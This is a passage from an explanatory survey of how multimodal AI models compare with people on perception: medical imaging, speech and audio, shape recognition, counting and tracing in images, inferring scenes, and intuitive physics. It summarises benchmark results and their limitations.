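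The MASAI trial tested AI in routine breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with the highest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that, among about 106,000 women, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so cancers found between screenings are a better sign of what each method missed. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which was enough to show that the AI method was no worse. The trial is strong evidence for radiologists working with AI, but it doesn't show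 that the software could read mammograms alone.

These systems are specialised, and each answers one question about one kind of scan. General multimodal models did much worse until recently. For *Radiology's Last Exam*, Datta and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult cases and asked for a diagnosis from the images. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Two months later the same group reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, the first general model to score higher than the trainees. Fifty hard cases are too few for precise rankings and are weak evidence about performance on routine scans. But a 21-point rise between models released a few months apart suggests that scores would be higher again in late 2026.

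*VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is an independent run of a benchmark with 161 tasks about laboratory images. Models may enlarge the images and run code, and a task counts as solved only if all three tries succeed (pass^3). In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest with 103 tasks (64%), two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Without a score for working biologists on the same tasks, we can't tell whether 64% is above or below human level.

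GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, each solved around three-quarters of the tasks at least once. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% every time, so most of its failures were on tasks that it got wrong on all three tries. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved only 45% every time, so its answers vary much more from one try to the next.

In one task, models must find the weight range of protein spot 22 in an image of a gel, a slab on which proteins separate by weight. The correct answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the scale in pixels, estimated the spot's weight at 48.7 kilodaltons, and was also right. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times, drew grids and reference lines, and answered 50 to 70. It had apparently measured the position of the printed number 22 instead of the faint spot, which is 13 pixels lower.

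More inspection doesn't reliably raise scores across the whole benchmark either. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but the two scored 60% and 59%.

### Speech, music and everyday sounds

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "meet me at the station" and the system writes "meet me at station", it has dropped one word in five, so its error rate is 20%.

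As with ImageNet, the first claim that machines matched people at transcribing speech depended on which people were chosen for comparison. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) tested a Microsoft system on recorded telephone calls. The system's error rate was 5.8% on calls between strangers and 11.0% on calls between friends and relatives, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. A year later, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM used the same recordings with a more careful transcription procedure and measured human error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%. The Microsoft system's error rate on calls between friends and relatives was about 60% higher than this new human rate.

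Machines now recognise clear speech by one person easily, and they have also caught up with human listeners in many kinds of noise. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, played recordings to British listeners and to several systems. Some of the speakers wore face masks, and some recordings had added noise. People beat every system except the large version of OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, which did better than people in every condition but pub noise. Unlike a steady hiss, pub noise contains other voices, so the listener has to keep track of the right one.

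Whisper also sometimes invents text, which human transcribers rarely do. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often with people who paused for longer, including people whose speech was impaired by a stroke or other brain damage. An invented sentence in a doctor's notes could do far more harm than a few misspelt names, but the word error rate measures only how many words are wrong.

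AI does less well on other sounds. The MMAU benchmark of Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues (2024) has 10,000 clips of speech, music and everyday sounds, with questions about each. People answered about 82% of the questions correctly, and the best model answered 53% correctly. A harder successor, *MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025), includes long recordings and questions about several clips at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59% on it.

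Even these scores may overstate how well the models hear. *Are You Really Listening?* (Zang, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) gave the questions from a popular music benchmark to language models that could not process audio. The best got 56% right from the wording alone, which matched or beat most models that heard the music. Tests of hearing should therefore also report a model's score without the audio. All of these audio models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between AI and human listeners is probably smaller in late 2026. But the evidence that AI has reached the level of ordinary listeners is much stronger for speech than for music or everyday sounds.

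### When only the shape is left

A photograph of a cat shows its outline, its fur, and inner details such as eyes and whiskers. Any of these might be enough to recognise the cat, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the system used. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) put shape and texture in conflict by giving a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant. People mostly said it was a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly said it was an elephant.

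In September 2026 the journal *iScience* published a larger experiment, led by Biyu He of New York University with Mugihiko Kato as first author. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes the method. The team altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories in several ways and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks:

- Solid black silhouettes kept the outline and removed everything inside it.
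- Patches of surface, such as fur, kept the texture and removed the outline.
- Pictures filled edge to edge with many small objects kept the inner detail but broke up the usual outline.

None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. They did worse than people when only the overall shape was available.

The study is the best evidence in this area that good scores on ordinary photographs can hide a weakness. It is less clear how far the weakness extends to current multimodal models. Südostschweiz describes the 200 models as deep neural networks with widely different designs and training methods. That description fits the image classifiers common in vision research, which choose a label from a fixed list. It does not establish that GPT-6 or Gemini 4 was tested, so the result does not show that either model failed.

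Researchers also disagree about the cause. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports the study's argument that the gap is structural and does not come from too little data or too small a network. If so, larger models of the same kind would keep failing. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* gives evidence against this view. Its experiment, which Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) also describe in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested whether 50 people and more than 1,000 networks could recognise things such as bananas and shovels from broken pieces of their outlines. With 12 categories, blind guessing would be right about 8% of the time. People stayed highly accurate and most networks were close to chance, but networks trained on billions of images began to approach human accuracy.

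*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measures how well vision models use shape, with pairs of images made from the same small pieces arranged to form different objects. A system gets credit only if it names both objects, and it can't tell them apart by texture, which is the same in each. The paper objects to the older approach of setting shape against texture because a system can be good at using both. Among the 86 networks tested, some of the best scores went to ones that had learned from images paired with text. This result is relevant to multimodal models, which often use such networks to take in images.

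An object's outline is only part of its shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading, shadows and inner edges also convey shape, especially from unusual angles. A kettle seen from directly above has an outline much like a saucepan's, but shadows still show where the spout and handle are. A model that fails on black silhouettes might therefore recognise objects well in a bright kitchen but have trouble recognising a backlit figure at dusk.

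## Counting, tracing and comparing what is in an image

Multimodal models that roughly match people at describing film scenes often miscount objects, lose track of a line where it crosses another, or miss a difference between two patterns. A person who can describe a plate of biscuits, by contrast, can usually count them. Errors in visual perception also caused most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, Google's benchmark of easy questions.

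Errors of this kind also appear in long descriptions. In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) compiled a checklist for each of 1,038 crowded images, including street scenes, documents and screenshots. Each image had only about four essential facts, and a description that got any of them wrong scored zero. The other descriptions were scored on details that models often get wrong. The best of 25 models averaged 70%.

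### How a model takes in an image

Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about how their models process images, but the usual design is well known. Software shrinks the image if it is too large and cuts it into square patches, for example 16 pixels on each side. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. A neural network called an encoder then turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patch's surroundings. Many designs then merge neighbouring patches, and merging them in groups of four would leave 1,024 lists. The language model receives these lists, called visual tokens, along with the question and writes its answer a piece at a time, often after reasoning at length in words.

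Detail can disappear at several points. For example, if software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a thread four pixels thick becomes one pixel thick, and a narrow gap between two threads may vanish.

The encoder can also lose detail, depending on which information it has learned to keep. Many encoders learned by matching photographs with captions. A caption such as "ropes on driftwood" is correct whichever rope lies on top, so this training does little to make an encoder record which rope crosses over the other. Cutting the image into patches doesn't force the encoder to lose detail, because a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values each contains 768 numbers, and a token can often hold more than that.

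The last stage at which detail can be lost is when the model reasons in words. Twenty dots scattered over a page form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction. A description such as "a cluster of dots in the upper left" leaves out nearly all of that information. The model can still use the visual tokens while it reasons, so it doesn't depend entirely on its description. But it can't recover detail missing from the tokens unless the harness enlarges part of the original image and encodes it again.

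The human eye sees sharply only in a small central area, so people move their eyes several times a second, and where they look depends on what they want to know. The psychologist Alfred Yarbus found that people's eyes took different paths over the same painting when he asked them different questions about it. People can also look again at a detail they are unsure of, such as a knot behind which they think two ropes may have swapped places.

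### ActiveVision

Researchers call this kind of looking active observation. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a benchmark that tests models on tasks that require it. It has 17 tasks with five images each, or 85 items in all. Three people attempted every item without help.

| Type of task | Examples | GPT-5.5 | Average of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
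| Scanning (5 tasks) | counting closed loops in a tangle, or separate fields in an aerial view | 3 of 25 | 95% |
| Tracing (5 tasks) | following a rope or a path through a maze | 1 of 25 | 100% |
| Comparing (7 tasks) | counting exact copies of a shape, or finding differences between two panels | 5 of 35 | 94% |

A program first drew each puzzle as a plain diagram, so its exact answer was known. An image generator then redrew the diagram as a realistic photograph, turning tangled curves into ropes on driftwood and mazes into hedges. If the generator had moved a crossing, the official answer would have been wrong. People scored from 94.1% to 97.6%, which suggests that this rarely happened.

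People averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per item. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 items (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three items.

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest increased the cost per item nearly a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. At the lowest setting, it did no better with the image than without it.

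In one tracing task, a photograph shows a tangle of ropes, and the solver must list the labelled points along the rope that starts at a green S. A person follows the rope from the S to the first crossing. The strand that continues in the same direction is probably the right one, so the person checks that its colour and thickness still match. If they don't, the person goes back and tries another strand. The person notes each label in turn until the rope ends.

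A model reasoning in words might write that the rope runs down the left side, passes under another and turns up to the right, but several ropes may fit that description. If the model makes one wrong choice at a crossing, it follows a different rope, and the labels after that are likely to be wrong. A system that chose correctly at 90% of crossings would get through ten of them without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99%, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

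Zhang, Tao and colleagues pooled 18 runs of five models on the three tasks that ask for an ordered list. Most answers went wrong in the first or second step, and none was entirely correct. The low scores are therefore not mainly due to the strict scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct list.

Models undercounted, and the shortfall grew as the true number rose. On two tasks about differences between panels, they missed 73% to 100% of the real differences but reported at most 21% of identical panels as different. A model that answered "the same" whenever it was unsure would produce this pattern. GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its three highest effort settings.

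The benchmark has only 85 items, so GPT-5.5's true accuracy on puzzles like these could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. A score of zero out of five on one task is even less informative, since a model that solved 45% of such items would get all five wrong about one time in twenty. The overall gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance, but the rankings of models on individual tasks mean very little. The test also predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

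### HumanSightBench

In November 2026, Su, Lin and colleagues tested newer models on a much larger set of questions, *HumanSightBench*. The benchmark has 2,876 questions about single images, sorted into 21 abilities. Each question had to be clear and have one correct answer that people could get from the image but not from the wording alone. Three adults, working independently and allowed to zoom in, also had to answer it correctly within 60 seconds.

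The researchers then removed questions that models already solved easily, so the scores probably exaggerate how often models fail on easy visual questions. They do not state which models they used for this, how often a model had to succeed, or how many questions they removed. The benchmark has no separate human average because it includes only questions that all three adults could answer.

The scores are pass@3, so a model gets credit if any of its three answers is correct. These are the results for three of the eight models:

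| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% | 22.9% |
| Line tracing | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Recognising contours | 61 | 24.6% | 68.9% | 54.1% |
| Reading single characters | 484 | 19.6% | 53.9% | 66.9% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 55.8% | 78.7% | 67.4% |
| All 21 abilities | 2,876 | 37.2% | 65.6% | 63.9% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 65.6%, and no model beat its 27.5% on counting. These scores are generous because a question counted as solved if at least one of three answers was correct. GPT-6 Astra's average on a single try at counting is therefore between 9.2% and 27.5%.

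One question asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries, and Kimi K2.6 answered 20, 18 and 16, even though their written reasoning went through the picture region by region and listed coordinates. Calling this question easy for people is a stretch, though. For it to pass the filter, three adults each had to count 106 rings in a minute, nearly two per second, and get exactly the right total.

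In one of the questions that need no counting, a comic-strip speech bubble contains the letters "cirto". Four leading models all read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. They gave the word that would make sense there instead of the letters on the page. Such a mistake could easily go unnoticed when a model copies a misspelt name from a form.

The comparison with people is inexact. People could enlarge the original image, whereas some of the models, including Qwen-3.8 Max, received a resized one. A language model marked the answers, and Su and colleagues do not report checking its decisions by hand. They caution that a wrong answer can come from misunderstanding the question or from bad reasoning, so failing their test does not prove that perception is at fault.

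The 84% for line tracing is very different from ActiveVision's results, but ActiveVision often requires every label along a route, in order, while HumanSightBench requires one short answer and allows three tries. Lucky guesses may account for some of the 84%, though probably not much, because GPT-5.6 Sol also had three tries and scored 28%. The result is good evidence that newer models can follow some lines in some pictures, but 25 questions are too few to establish how many.

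### Children's puzzles, clocks and clinical tests

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions inspired by textbooks and visual tests for children under 12, including mazes, spotting the odd one out and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. On stacked blocks, where some are hidden behind others, the adults got every question right and no model scored above 20.5%.

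The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children from one school. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the average three-year-old but answered about four fewer questions correctly than the average six-year-old, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The scores date from January 2026, and the rapid gains on HumanSightBench suggest that newer models would do considerably better.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) object that broad tests mix perception with other abilities, so they wrote questions about single perceptual skills for *PerceptionBench*. They based these questions on an analysis of where models had failed on other benchmarks. This should make it easier to find out what a model can't do, but questions based on known failures have the same drawback as HumanSightBench's filtered ones.

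*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from students at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, who in October 2025 looked for problems that seemed easy but that leading chatbots could not solve. The best model scored 57% on the 21 questions about counting things in pictures. There is no human baseline. The paper also mentions drawing a clock that shows a requested time as one known failure. Reading a clock also requires close comparison, because the hands may differ only in length and a small error in an angle changes the time.

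In 2025 Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs of the University of Auckland gave three models from 2024 a set of 51 neuropsychological tests, many of which clinicians use to assess how brain damage has affected a patient's sight. The models were good at naming objects but had deficits in more basic visual skills that would be clinically significant in a person. People with brain damage can also lose some visual skills and keep others, but the comparison is loose because a patient has lost an ability that the models may never have acquired.

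Rong and Han (2026), in *UNICBench*, tested 45 models on counting in images, documents and sound clips, and found strong results on some basic tasks but large gaps on the hardest ones. The size of the problem seems to be part of the difficulty. In *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), which uses pictures of simple shapes, every model became less accurate as the problems got larger. A model that reliably counts five mugs may therefore be useless for counting 106 rings.

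### What causes the failures

Researchers know much more about how models fail than why. Too little reasoning is not the main cause, because GPT-5.5 remained far below people on ActiveVision even at its highest reasoning setting. The remaining possible causes are the encoder, the limits of looking back at a fixed set of tokens, and reasoning in words.

*Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry* has some of the most direct evidence about the encoder. It tested models on images with hidden text and similar puzzles, and examined which parts of each image the network gave weight to. It reports that the encoder favoured whole objects over the textures that formed the characters, and that the language model gave weight to irrelevant regions and missed the ones that contained the text. Training the encoder further quickly improved the results, while training the language model did not. This is good evidence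 that the encoder was a bottleneck on those puzzles, though it may not be the main problem when a model has to count ropes or compare shapes.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of active observation. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it. A model can fail to trace a rope because it never goes back to the relevant tokens, or because the encoder has already blurred the crossings, in which case going back would not help. Both problems would give the same low score. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary how well a model can go back to its tokens while keeping the quality of those tokens the same.

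The evidence that putting images into words causes errors is mixed. Chen and colleagues argue that models lose the exact geometry of shapes when they turn them into verbal descriptions. They illustrate this with Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning on a puzzle in which three winding lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. The model confidently described each route but swapped the destinations of the cup and the apple core. Such examples are hard to interpret because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The description would also be wrong if the model had confused the lines before putting them into words.

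Experiments that vary the amount of verbal reasoning have had mixed results. *Do You See Me* (2026), a benchmark on which people scored 95.8% and the top models averaged below 50%, found that asking models to reason step by step could make them worse on complex images. On BabyVision, however, the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% in the version that reasons before answering and 19.5% in the version that doesn't. Reasoning in words probably helps when a picture follows a rule that can be put into words, and hurts when the answer depends on the exact shape of an outline.

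GPT-6 Astra's score of 84% on line tracing is also evidence against the strongest version of these explanations, that no model of the usual design can follow a line. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI has not published how the model processes images and may have changed the design.

### How much the proposed remedies help

The simplest remedy is to let a model crop and enlarge parts of the image. This gives the encoder more pixels for the same object, so it should help most when the answer is in one small area, such as the number on a distant bus. It should help less with tracing a rope that winds across the whole picture, because the model still has to join up the pieces.

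The measured benefit of cropping is unclear. Wizwand's *Fine-grained Perception on V*Bench*, a table of results on the small-detail benchmark V*, lists two models that use image tools, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, at 81.8% and 81.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.8% without such tools. A better model without cropping can therefore match a weaker one that has it, but cropping may still help, since the models differ in other ways too.

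Writing vision code has produced much larger gains. Zhang, Tao and colleagues gave ActiveVision to three coding agents, which could write programs to measure the image and inspect the results. The agents scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. They did best at comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure how well it matches each candidate. On tracing, the agent running Claude Fable 5 solved 10 of 25 items, and the other two solved 1 and 3. No agent solved any of the five items on counting tangled loops.

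One failure shows why code isn't a complete answer. The task was to count the enclosed areas in a network of strands and beads laid out on cobblestones. For a connected network whose strands don't cross, Euler's formula gives the number of enclosed areas:

areas = strands − beads + 1

The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The agent's program confused cracks between the stones with parts of the network and wrongly counted 67 strands and 56 beads. It then correctly calculated 67 − 56 + 1 = 12 from those counts.

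The agents could have caught some of these mistakes by inspecting their own output. In a hedge maze, a program treated a shadowed hedge as an open path and drew a route through it. The agent looked at the drawn route, stated that it never crossed a hedge, and submitted the wrong answer. Code therefore means a model has less close looking to do, but the model still needs to see well enough to check the result.

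Santelmo and colleagues found a related problem with text-only questions. When they let 11 models run code, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 9. In some failures, the code was correct but the model had copied the input into it incorrectly.

Using code is also slow and expensive. The ActiveVision agents took 12 to 15 minutes per item and cost $2.74 to $7.63, while people took about half a minute. This might be acceptable for checking a wiring diagram once, but not for a robot that has to identify which cable to pull.

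Another idea is to have the model draw its solution, such as a path through a maze. Chen and colleagues tested this with 280 of their questions adapted for image generators. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of the three generators solved a single maze. They call the approach promising for tracing, but their results give little support for that, since the best score on tracing tasks was 6.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with the scores for written answers, because the questions and marking differ. The systems tested could only draw, and one that could also look at its lines and correct them might do better.

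The last remedies change the model itself. *Do You See Me* reports that further training on tasks like its own improved accuracy by only 11%. Making models larger has also helped only a little. On BabyVision, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 13.1% with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to 22.2% with 235 billion.

| Remedy | Test and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
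| More reasoning effort | ActiveVision, GPT-5.5 | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| Writing vision code | ActiveVision, GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Writing vision code | ActiveVision, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Writing vision code | ActiveVision, Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| A larger model | BabyVision, Qwen3-VL | 13.1% | 22.2% |

New generations of models have brought larger gains than most of these remedies. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, accuracy on HumanSightBench rose by 56 percentage points for line tracing and 17 for counting. Part of this gain could be an artefact if the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to filter out easy questions. OpenAI has not disclosed what produced the rest, such as a better encoder or more training on such pictures, so it is hard to predict whether counting will soon improve as much as tracing has.

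## Inferring what a scene implies about space, causes and people

When a model miscounts mugs or loses track of a rope, the picture still contains the answer. People also infer things that a picture doesn't show. A driver judges whether the car will fit between two parked ones. Someone who finds an overturned bowl and a wet floor can guess that the dog knocked the bowl over, and someone who sees a man stop running can often tell that he has missed his bus. People make these judgements by combining what they see with everyday knowledge of how objects and people behave.

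### Humanity's Sixth Sense

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 multimodal models on 522 questions of this kind, 288 about still images and 234 about silent videos. Trained annotators wrote the questions under three rules. Each question had to require more than good eyesight, so reviewers rejected it if enlarging part of the image made the answer obvious. Any attentive adult had to be able to answer it without calculation or special training, and all the reviewers had to agree on the answer.

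The annotators wrote 3,466 questions, of which 1,164 survived the first round of review, 559 the second and 522 the third. Unlike the filters used for Humanity's First Exam and HumanSightBench, this process did not exclude questions for being answerable by models.

Models answer in their own words. Each question has a checklist of facts, usually only one, and an answer counts as correct only if it contains all of them. Claude Opus 5 marked the answers against the checklists without seeing the images. When models from two other companies re-marked a sample of answers, each pair of markers agreed on more than 95% of them, although this doesn't show that human markers would have agreed too.

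Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. They also reported whether they were sure, and even on the 63 questions where they weren't, they got 85.7% right. The figures are consistent with only one person answering each question, or about 26 questions per person.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models, at 53.6% on a single try at its highest reasoning effort. Scale Labs has since added Gemini 4 Argon to its leaderboard at 55.4%, but both scores are uncertain by about four points either way, so the two models are effectively tied. Without the image or video, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% and got only 4 of the 522 questions right on all three tries. Most of its successes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat passed in front of another boat or behind it.

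| Type of question | Number | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | 134 | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Space and physical objects | 176 | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% | 37.5% |
| Social understanding | 110 | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| Patterns and consequences | 102 | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| All | 522 | 93.1% | 53.6% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

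Social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models, which averaged 24.4% on social questions and 34.1% on the rest. Part of the reason is that three-quarters of the social questions use video, compared with 37% of the others, and models scored an average of 7.3 points lower on video than on images. By a rough calculation, this explains only about 3 points of the 10-point difference. People also found the social questions harder than most, so GPT-6 Astra trailed them by only slightly more on those questions (43 points) than on questions about space (41 points).

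### Two more books on a shelf

One photograph shows a long row of bound law journals, seen at an angle. The question is whether two more white books, the same size as those already there, would fit in front of a light blue book, before the separator.

The gap between the light blue book and the separator looks narrow, but there is another gap between the white and orange books, and the books lean slightly. If someone straightened them and pushed them to the left, the gaps would join and leave plenty of room for two more, so the official answer is yes.

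GPT-6 Astra answered no, because the light blue book was almost against the separator. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 also answered no, and each of the three models gave that answer on all three tries, according to *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a post by Elorian, the AI company that built the benchmark with Scale AI.

The models may have misjudged the width of the gaps, or they may have considered only the gap next to the separator, without accounting for moving the books. Their answers don't show which explanation is right. The question also doesn't state that the books may be moved. Most people would assume this, and the benchmark partly tests such assumptions, but someone who took the question literally could defend the answer "no".

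### Why models get these questions wrong

Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 assign a main cause to each of 8,573 failed first tries by 24 of the models:

| Kind of error | Share | Commonest causes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 53% | misidentifying an object, person or role (20%); misjudging size, distance or fit (12%); misreading which way something faces (12%) |
| Inference about what is unseen | 41% | missing the decisive cue (21%); misreading motion or the order of events (8%); misjudging a hidden quantity (7%) |
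| Reasoning from correct facts | 5% | misjudging a line of sight (3%) |

The boundary between the first two rows is debatable. In one video, a man in green stands in the road as a marching band approaches, and the question is why he isn't crossing. He has stopped to photograph the band, but GPT-6 Sol answered that he was accompanying the parade. This error belongs in the second row because the model missed a cue, but it could also be considered a failure of perception because the man is visibly holding up a phone or camera. Counting all missed cues as failures of perception would raise perception's share to about 74%.

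The 5% for reasoning is also less certain than it looks. Claude Opus 5 assigned the labels based on the question, the official answer and the model's answer, apparently without seeing the image. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged only 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a sentence or two, so they give little evidence of whether it saw the scene correctly and then reasoned badly.

Different models tended to fail in the same way. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of those models failed for the same labelled cause. The models may share weaknesses, but the same pattern would appear if the official answer was wrong or if the labeller guessed the cause from the question.

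### What tools and extra reasoning changed

Guo and colleagues also ran four models on 388 of the questions in coding harnesses that let the models crop and enlarge images, extract frames from videos and write programs.

| Model and harness | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% |
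| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% |

The two Claude models improved the most, but they also used 12 to 14 times as much reasoning as before, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

Across the four models, failures on the first try fell from 944 to 759. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and misidentified objects, people or roles fell from 181 to 147. A question about what a man in a 20-minute film notices that makes him approach a couple shows how this can happen. GPT-6 Astra first answered that the woman was looking at him through opera glasses. With tools, it laid out timestamped frames from the film in a grid, found the right few seconds, enlarged those frames and saw that she had dropped her handkerchief.

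Tools barely changed the number of depth errors, in which a model treats two things that overlap in the flat image as lined up in the real scene. There were 102 of these errors before the tools were added and 101 after. The harnesses fixed about a quarter of the original errors, so roughly as many new ones must have appeared.

Claude Opus 5 made an error with tools that it did not make without them. A photograph shows a bald man with a light bulb hanging above him, and the question is where the bulb would land if it fell. Without tools, the model correctly answered on all three tries that it would land behind him. With tools, it measured the bulb's position in pixels, drew a vertical line down the photograph, found that the line crossed his head, and answered that the bulb would hit him. It had noted that the bulb would miss if it hung half a metre further back, but dismissed the idea. Enlarging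 or measuring a flat image does not reveal how far back the bulb hangs. The lighting showed that it was behind him, because it put a sheen on the top of his head but cast no shadow under his chin.

More reasoning effort usually helped. GPT-6 Astra gained between 8 and 16 points in each of the four areas from its lowest setting to its highest, but some scores fell at intermediate settings. On questions about what happened before a picture was taken, its score dropped from 64% to 50% when its effort went up one level, then rose to 56% at the next. Guo and colleagues take such drops as a sign that these questions do not mainly require deliberate reasoning. The bulb example fits that interpretation, since the model's first impression was correct and it abandoned that impression after further reasoning.

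Chance probably also explains much of the drop. The drop amounts to only seven of the 50 questions of this type, each tried once, and it was the largest among about a hundred such comparisons. There is better evidence that extra effort brought moderate gains and left the models far below people.

### Intuitive physics

Intuitive physics is the everyday understanding that lets people expect a ball to roll off a sloping table or a cup to stay where it is when someone walks in front of it. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tests it with videos of possible and impossible events. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) lists the four principles behind them:

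- Objects continue to exist when out of sight.
- They do not change into something else.
- They move along unbroken paths.
- They do not pass through each other.

People scored about 96% by majority vote, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. The best multimodal model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 64% on the easy videos and only slightly above chance on the rest.

Newer models have been tested on harder questions, but without people for comparison. In *PhysVista*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed models the first part of a video and asked them to choose what would happen next. Claude Opus 5.5 got 58.5% right and GPT-6 Sol 46.7%. When the question changed a condition, such as replacing an icy surface with a cobbled road, they scored 49.6% and 44.5%. Both did much better at putting four shuffled frames in order, scoring 90.7% and 82.7%. Some wrong options differ from the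 right one only in degree, such as whether an object stops just before a mark or exactly at it. People might find these hard too, so the scores don't show how far below human level the models are.

A specialised system has been about as accurate as people on one physics test. In the test, Physion, the solver watches about a second and a half of a computer-generated scene and predicts whether two objects will touch. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took V-JEPA2, a network that had learned from unlabelled video, and used about 8,000 example clips to train a small additional network to turn V-JEPA2's output into predictions. The system was right on 73.2% of 1,200 new clips, compared with 74.2% for people.

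The two were good at different things:

| Scene | V-JEPA2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6% | 63.8% |
| Collisions | 83.8% | 80.3% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% |

The model's majority prediction differed from the human majority on 26.4% of clips, while the majorities of two random halves of the human group, each with about 50 people, differed on only 4.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model relies on regularities in the visible scene, whereas people mentally run the scene forward. Their evidence is suggestive at best, as they acknowledge, because they compared patterns of errors and did not observe how the model or people reach an answer. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to people's, the two would differ on about 39% of clips rather than 26.4%, so the model and people must find many of the same clips hard.

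Matched pairs of videos make it harder to succeed by recognising familiar scenes. In Physion++, a successor to Physion, the two videos in a pair can reach the same arrangement of objects but end differently because of a hidden property such as friction or mass. The solver has to work out that property from how the objects moved earlier, and gets credit only for predicting both outcomes correctly. According to the figures in *PhysMind* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 22.4% of pairs right, compared with 22.9% for random guessing. The PhysMind system, which turns the video into a simulation and runs it, got only 27.1%.

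### Long videos

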